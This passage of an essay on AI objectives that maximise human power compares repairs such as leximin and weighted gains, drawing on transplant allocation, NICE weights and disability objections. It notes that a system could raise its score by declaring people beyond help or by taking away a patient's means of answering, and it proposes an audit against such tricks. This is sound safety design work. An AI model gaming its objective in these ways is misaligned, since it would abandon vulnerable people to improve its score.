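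The 2026 version of the goal-attainment measure has a subtler flaw, which also appeared in the example of Ana's lamp. It gives the man a higher score with a guardian who ignores his wishes and always picks the same house than with a supporter who tries to follow them, unless the supporter is right at least 71% of the time. Someone learning to understand a person who does not speak may take months to become that accurate, and until then the man would score higher with the guardian.

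Supporters can also mistake their own wishes for the person's. In the 1990s, researchers tested a method called facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. When they showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, the typed answers matched the helper's picture. The helpers believed they were not choosing the words. An AI system that interprets someone's sounds or brain signals could make the same mistake on a much larger scale. Its designer should run the same kind of test, with the system unable to see or guess what the person is responding to.

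Ana's guardian may have evidence of what she would want, such as what she told her family before her injury. Following those wishes respects a choice she made while she could still make one. If a person has never shown a detectable preference, even the best interpretation is mostly the interpreter's own judgement. That person's power is 0 bits with or without a guardian, and should be scored that way. The guardian still has to decide whether to move the bed nearer the window or ask for stronger pain relief, and an AI system advising on such decisions can't get the answer from a measure of power.

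## Choosing a repair, and what each one gives up

A designer has to prevent people whose power is fixed near zero from distorting the system's choices about everyone else, and also give the system a reason to look after those people. Most repairs only prevent the distortion, and some of those fail when a tiny gain in those people's power becomes possible.

| Repair | Choice among the first four options | Choice once Tiny Gain is available |
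|---|---|---|
| Leave out anyone whose power no option can raise, then use maximin | Help Ben | Tiny Gain |
| Leximin, ignoring differences of up to 0.1 bits | Help Ben | Help Ben |
| Make the largest shortfall in bits as small as possible | Help Dan | Help Dan |
| Make the smallest share of attainable power as large as possible | Help Ben | Tiny Gain |
| Add up gains, counting them for more when people have less | Help Ben | Help Ben |

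A separate requirement of care can accompany any of these rules.

### Leaving people out of the comparison

The simplest repair is to drop Ana and apply maximin to the other three people. The lowest level is then 3 bits under Help Ben, 1 bit under Keep and Help Dan, and 0 under Strip Everyone, so the objective can guide a choice again. But once Tiny Gain is available, Ana's power can be raised, so she returns to the comparison and Tiny Gain wins. A designer can prevent this by leaving out anyone whose power the system cannot raise by at least, say, 0.1 bits.

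A more serious problem is that the system can score higher by declaring people beyond help. If it could leave out Ben as well, the lowest level under Keep would jump from 1 bit to 6, which is Cleo's level. Helping Ben would raise it only to 3. This gives the system a reason to stop looking for devices that might help Ben, or even to take away his means of answering. Someone other than the system should decide whom to leave out before it considers its options, and every option's score should leave out the same people. This would remove most of the incentive. Even an honest decision may be wrong, since an unresponsive patient who fails one brain-activity test may still have an 18% chance of being able to follow commands.

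Disaster medicine has a similar category. When there are too many casualties for the staff to treat, some triage systems classify people as "expectant" if they are alive but unlikely to survive with the care available. Rescuers treat others first, give expectant patients pain relief and comfort where they can, and reassess them when more help arrives. A power objective that leaves people out should likewise provide for their care and reassess whether they can be included when more help becomes available.

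Exclusion becomes discrimination when a rule names kinds of people. Under a 2010 Alabama plan for rationing ventilators, people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia might be considered poor candidates. The state withdrew the plan in 2020 after disability groups complained. That spring, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service, had to correct its guidance on intensive care for COVID-19. The guidance relied on a frailty scale that gives people a worse score if they need help with daily life, but many disabled people need such help without being any less likely to survive. A power score near zero also mainly reflects dependence on others, so it is no better a guide to who would benefit from treatment.

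### Ignoring differences of less than a tenth of a bit

Leximin with a tolerance treats two levels as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1 bits. Ana's difference of 0.01 bits then counts as a tie, so Help Ben beats Tiny Gain on the next comparison, 3 to 1. The full ranking is Help Ben, Help Dan, Keep, Tiny Gain, Strip Everyone.

But small differences can add up to one that counts. Suppose three options differ only in what they give Ana and Ben.

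| Option | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.08 | 2 |
| C | 0.16 | 1 |

A beats B, because Ana's levels count as equal and Ben has more under A. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because Ana's levels in those two differ by 0.16, which is more than the tolerance. A system that always switches to a better option would cycle through the three options forever, paying for new equipment at every switch.

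Losses can go undetected in the same way. If the system takes 0.09 bits from Ben on ten occasions, each time to help Dan, every loss is within the tolerance, yet Ben's power falls from 1 bit to 0.1. Comparing every option with a fixed starting point would detect the total loss.

Rounding each level to the nearest tenth of a bit prevents cycles, because each option then has one fixed list of levels. But it creates arbitrary cutoffs. Levels of 0.049 and 0.051 round to 0 and 0.1, so a difference of 0.002 bits can outweigh everything that happens to people with more power. Levels of 0.051 and 0.149 both round to 0.1, so a difference of 0.098 bits is ignored.

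In a large population, someone will nearly always be close to a rounding edge. If 50 people have low levels spread evenly across the scale, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one is within 0.005 bits of an edge. An error of that size could change the whole ranking, so rounding protects leximin from noise only when few people are near the bottom.

Any tolerance also excludes some real improvements. A device that gets a patient's yes or no through correctly 65% of the time provides about 0.07 bits, so a tolerance of 0.1 bits would exclude it. Many patients' first attempts at communicating may be no better than that.

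### Comparing people with what they could have had

Another repair, a variant of the earlier rule based on people's complaints, compares each person's power with the most that any available option would give them. With the first four options, that maximum is 0 bits for Ana, 3 for Ben, 6 for Cleo and 14 for Dan. The choice then depends on whether the designer measures how many bits each person is below their maximum or what share of it they have.

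| Option | Largest shortfall in bits | Smallest share of attainable power |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 (Dan) | 0.33 (Ben) |
| Help Ben | 4 (Dan) | 0.71 (Dan) |
| Help Dan | 2 (Ben) | 0.33 (Ben) |
| Strip Everyone | 14 (Dan) | 0 (Ben, Cleo and Dan) |

Minimising the largest shortfall favours Help Dan, because powerful people often have the most bits to gain. That defeats the purpose of an objective meant to put the least powerful first. Using shares instead of bits avoids this problem and favours Help Ben.

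But Ana's share is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. If a programmer enters it as 0, every option scores 0 and the objective again can't rank them. The designer has to drop her, which brings back the problem of deciding whom to leave out. Once Tiny Gain is available, her share can be calculated, but the result is worse, because a hundredth of a bit for Ana then matters as much as 14 bits for Dan. She has all of her attainable power under Tiny Gain and none under any other option, so Tiny Gain scores 0.33 and every other option scores 0.

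As with complaints, adding an option the system rejects can change the result. If one option would give Dan 35 bits and everyone else 0, his share under Help Ben falls to 29%, and Help Dan wins with 33%. Leaving options off the list can do as much harm. If nobody lists Help Ben, Ben counts as already having all the power he could have, and the system scores well by never looking for ways to help him.

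If options are compared two at a time, the other options on the list don't affect the result, but the comparisons can form a cycle. Fleurbaey and colleagues give an example with three people, using shortfalls in the square root of each person's benefit. The outcome (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15).

### Counting gains for more when people have less

A designer can instead add up everyone's gains and losses, giving more weight to those of people with little power. Suppose each of a person's first 2 bits counts four times, each of the next 6 counts twice, and any bits above 8 count once. Compared with Keep, Help Ben then scores +6 (4 for Ben's second bit and 2 for his third), Help Dan +4, Tiny Gain about −10 and Strip Everyone −42.

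If nothing can change Ana's power, she adds nothing to any of these differences, so the system does not have to leave her out. She also does not weaken its preference for helping Ben, provided it chooses by the differences between scores. With Heitzig and Potham's soft aggregate, much of that preference was lost because their system compares ratios of totals.

As with any finite weights, enough small gains to powerful people can outweigh Ben's last bit. Here it would take 401 people with more than 8 bits, each gaining a hundredth of a bit. A designer who finds that unacceptable could also guarantee a minimum level of power to everyone who can reach it.

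Someone also has to choose the weights and justify them. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, show that impartiality alone does not justify priority for the worse-off. An impartial observer, who might turn out to be anyone, will often give more wealth to people who are already better off. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer get priority by adding a principle of solidarity. A designer who wants priority will also have to argue for it directly.

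Health economists have put weights like these into practice. They measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by a score for their quality. Since 2022, NICE has multiplied a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 if patients with the disease stand to lose at least 12 QALYs, or at least 85% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect. The multiplier rises to 1.7 if they stand to lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95%. Norway looks at the number of QALYs lost and the Netherlands at the proportion, which is the same choice that separated Help Dan from Help Ben.

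Because the weight multiplies the gain, a treatment that does nothing for a dying patient scores 1.7 × 0 = 0. The priority is also modest compared with Heitzig and Potham's formula, in which, with ξ = 1, a person's first bit counts 1,024 times as much as another person's eleventh.

The steps between weights do create sharp cutoffs. In 2024, NICE rejected the drug Enhertu for a type of advanced breast cancer that had qualified for a weight of 1.2. Charities objected that an earlier rule for end-of-life treatments would have been more generous to the drug.

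### How US lung allocation combines urgency and benefit

The best-documented attempt to combine need and benefit in one number comes from lung transplantation in the United States. From 2005 to 2023, patients' places in the queue depended largely on a lung allocation score, which Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, give as

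score = 100 × (*T* − 2*W* + 730) / 1095

Here *W* is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and *T* is the number in the first year after one. The benefit of a transplant is *T* − *W*. Subtracting *W* a second time gives priority to patients who would otherwise die soon. The other numbers put the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

Unlike NICE's weights, this formula adds urgency to benefit instead of multiplying the two, so patients can score highly even if a transplant would not help them. A patient who would live five days with or without new lungs scores 66, while one who would live 200 days without them and 340 with them scores 61. In practice, doctors keep patients off the waiting list if they think a transplant cannot help, so the formula depends on doctors excluding the right patients.

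In bits, the same approach would subtract twice each person's power without help from their power with help. That gives 1 for Ben, 0 for Ana and −6 for Dan. But if help could raise Ben only from 1 bit to 1.9, his score would be −0.1, and Ana would come first even though help could not raise her power. A designer should therefore multiply each person's gain by a weight, so that someone who cannot gain power never gets priority.

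According to the review *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the typical wait fell from almost three years to less than 141 days after the score was introduced, and waiting-list deaths fell by 31% between 2004 and 2007. The score was less successful at predicting survival. It ranked 72% of patients correctly by how long they would survive without a transplant, but only 57% by how long they would survive after one. It also overstated how close the sickest patients were to death, and this error grew as scores rose.

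The formula that replaced it in March 2023 is particularly sensitive to errors of this kind. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the details. (OPTN, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, runs the US transplant system.) The new score gave up to 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival over five years, 25 for being a child or a past organ donor, 15 for being hard to match with a donor and 10 for being near the donor hospital. Survival points rise in a straight line, but urgency points follow the curve

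25 × (25^(1 − *W*/365) − 1) / 24

A patient who can expect to live for half of the next year gets only about 4 of the 25 urgency points. Most of the rest go to people within weeks of death. A ten-day difference in predicted survival changes the score by 2.2 points for someone about to die, but by only 0.1 for someone likely to survive the year.

The new score still relies on doctors to keep people off the list. The patient who would live five days with or without a transplant gets 23.9 points for urgency and survival combined. A patient who would live 200 days without a transplant, and 1,400 of the next 1,826 days with one, gets 22.6.

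OPTN (2024) found that in the score's first year the transplant rate rose by 16%, while the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, found that deaths among the most urgent patients were 37% lower in 2024 than in 2015, although this group had grown as a share of the list. Donor numbers also grew, so the score doesn't explain all of the improvement. Overall waiting-list deaths rose again in 2024, which Valapour and colleagues think may be temporary. According to Shin and colleagues, giving more lungs to very sick patients does not seem to have reduced survival soon after transplantation.

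The averages hid problems for particular groups. People with blood type O began to receive fewer transplants, and OPTN had to change the score after six months. Patients under 150 cm tall get so many extra points that they now receive transplants faster than those between 150 and 160 cm, who had the highest death rate of any height group in 2024. At a meeting of its lung committee, OPTN (2025) also noted that patients with diseases of the lung's blood vessels were more likely to die or become too sick while waiting, even after reviewers had approved an exception for them. The urgency formula may not fully account for these diseases. A designer should likewise track results separately for newborns, dying people and unresponsive patients.

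Weights can also change for reasons unrelated to patients' needs. In May 2026, OPTN raised the points for being near the donor hospital from 10 to 15 and cut the points for all other factors in proportion, to simplify logistics because more and more organs were going to people out of order. In the public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the University of Minnesota's lung transplant programme warned that this could harm patients who are hard to match, who often need lungs from far away. Several patients wrote that OPTN's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. People who are hard to help will always score poorly on efficiency, so a designer should decide in advance who may change the weights and what evidence they need.

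### The disability objection

Disabled people have long objected to QALYs. If a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health, saving a disabled person's life counts for less than saving someone else's. In 1992, the US government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing treatment partly on these grounds. A 2024 federal rule bars health programmes that receive federal money from denying care based on measures that discount the value of extending disabled people's lives.

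Measuring power in bits has the same flaw. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a year of Dan's life counts as 22, a year of Ben's as 4 and a year of Ana's as 0, so a system with one ventilator would give it to Dan. The extra weight for people with little power doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to Ben's bits, and he has just one.

Valuing every life equally, whatever its quality, would be fairer in this case, but raising Ben from 1 bit to 3 would then add no value. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US research organisation, addresses this problem by also reporting a measure that counts every added year of life equally and still gives credit for improvements in quality. A designer can similarly keep decisions about whose life to save out of the power score, and use bits only to compare what happens to people while they are alive.

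### A separate requirement of care

Those decisions need their own rule, and so does the everyday care of people who have no power to gain. The designer can require the system to ensure that everyone has food, warmth, pain relief, clean skin, company and regular checks for any ability to communicate. Hospitals already decide on basic care separately from transplants. A patient whom a transplant can't save doesn't get new lungs but still gets morphine and nursing, which don't depend on a lung score.

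In the earlier example, releasing Cleo from looking after Ana raised Cleo's power by 1 bit and lowered nobody else's. With a care requirement, the system could release her only if it found someone to take her place. The requirement can't replace the power objective, though, because people under Strip Everyone could still be warm, fed and comfortable.

If the designer adds care and power together in one score, a large enough gain for Dan could outweigh the harm of leaving Ana in pain. Making care a condition that every option must meet avoids this. Heitzig and Potham mention the reverse arrangement, in which a system pursues some other goal on condition that human power does not fall, and they warn that such a condition may be impossible to meet. A care requirement can be impossible to meet too, for instance if it forbids all pain and one patient has pain that no drug relieves.

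The requirement should therefore specify what the system must provide, such as the pain relief good doctors would offer, rather than a condition every patient must reach. It also needs a limit, such as the standard of a well-run hospital. Without one, the system could use all its resources to make one patient very slightly more comfortable, which is the Tiny Gain problem again.

A drawback of this repair is that the system needs a view of what is good for people, which the power objective was meant to avoid. For basic care, that view can be modest. Nurses already judge pain in newborns and people with advanced dementia from their faces, crying and body tension. The system could also override people who can decide for themselves, so anyone able to refuse a kind of care must be free to do so.

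Weighted gains with a separate care requirement seem to give up the least. This combination keeps everyone in the comparison, limits how much the system will give up for a tiny gain, and gives it a reason to look after Ana. Its main weakness is that many small gains can still outweigh one person's serious loss.

### A short audit

A designer can test any power objective with five checks, starting with the four-person example and then using realistic cases.

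1. Add one person whose power is 0 under every option, and see whether the system's choices or their probabilities change. Repeat the test with 16 such people, and with one person fixed at 5 bits. Maximin fails at once. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, nothing changes as long as the system compares differences.

2. Add random errors as large as the system's real ones, separately for each option, and run each choice thousands of times. Under leximin, errors of a few thousandths of a bit in Ana's power led to Strip Everyone about 8% of the time. With the 4, 2 and 1 weights, an error of 0.01 bits in her power moves a score by 0.04, and the closest options are 2 apart.

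3. Offer a gain of 0.01 bits to the person with the least power, and keep raising its cost to others until the system refuses. With the 4, 2 and 1 weights, the system would take at most 0.04 bits from Dan or 0.02 from Cleo. Under leximin, there is almost no limit. The people responsible for the system should see this figure and decide whether they can defend it.

4. Offer a trick that raises the score without giving anyone more control. Examples include a sensor that turns a newborn's movements into sounds, a rigid daily routine for a passive patient, and the chance to declare Ben beyond help. Such tricks don't require dishonesty. In 2018, US heart allocation began to give higher priority to patients on certain short-term devices that support the heart. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that doctors then used these devices significantly more, partly because of the higher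 priority. They made significantly less use of a longer-term implanted pump, whose users had lost priority.

5. Check that Strip Everyone comes last in every one of these tests, including when options tie and when everyone under Strip Everyone is well cared for. If it ever ties with Keep or beats it, the objective is not safe to use.
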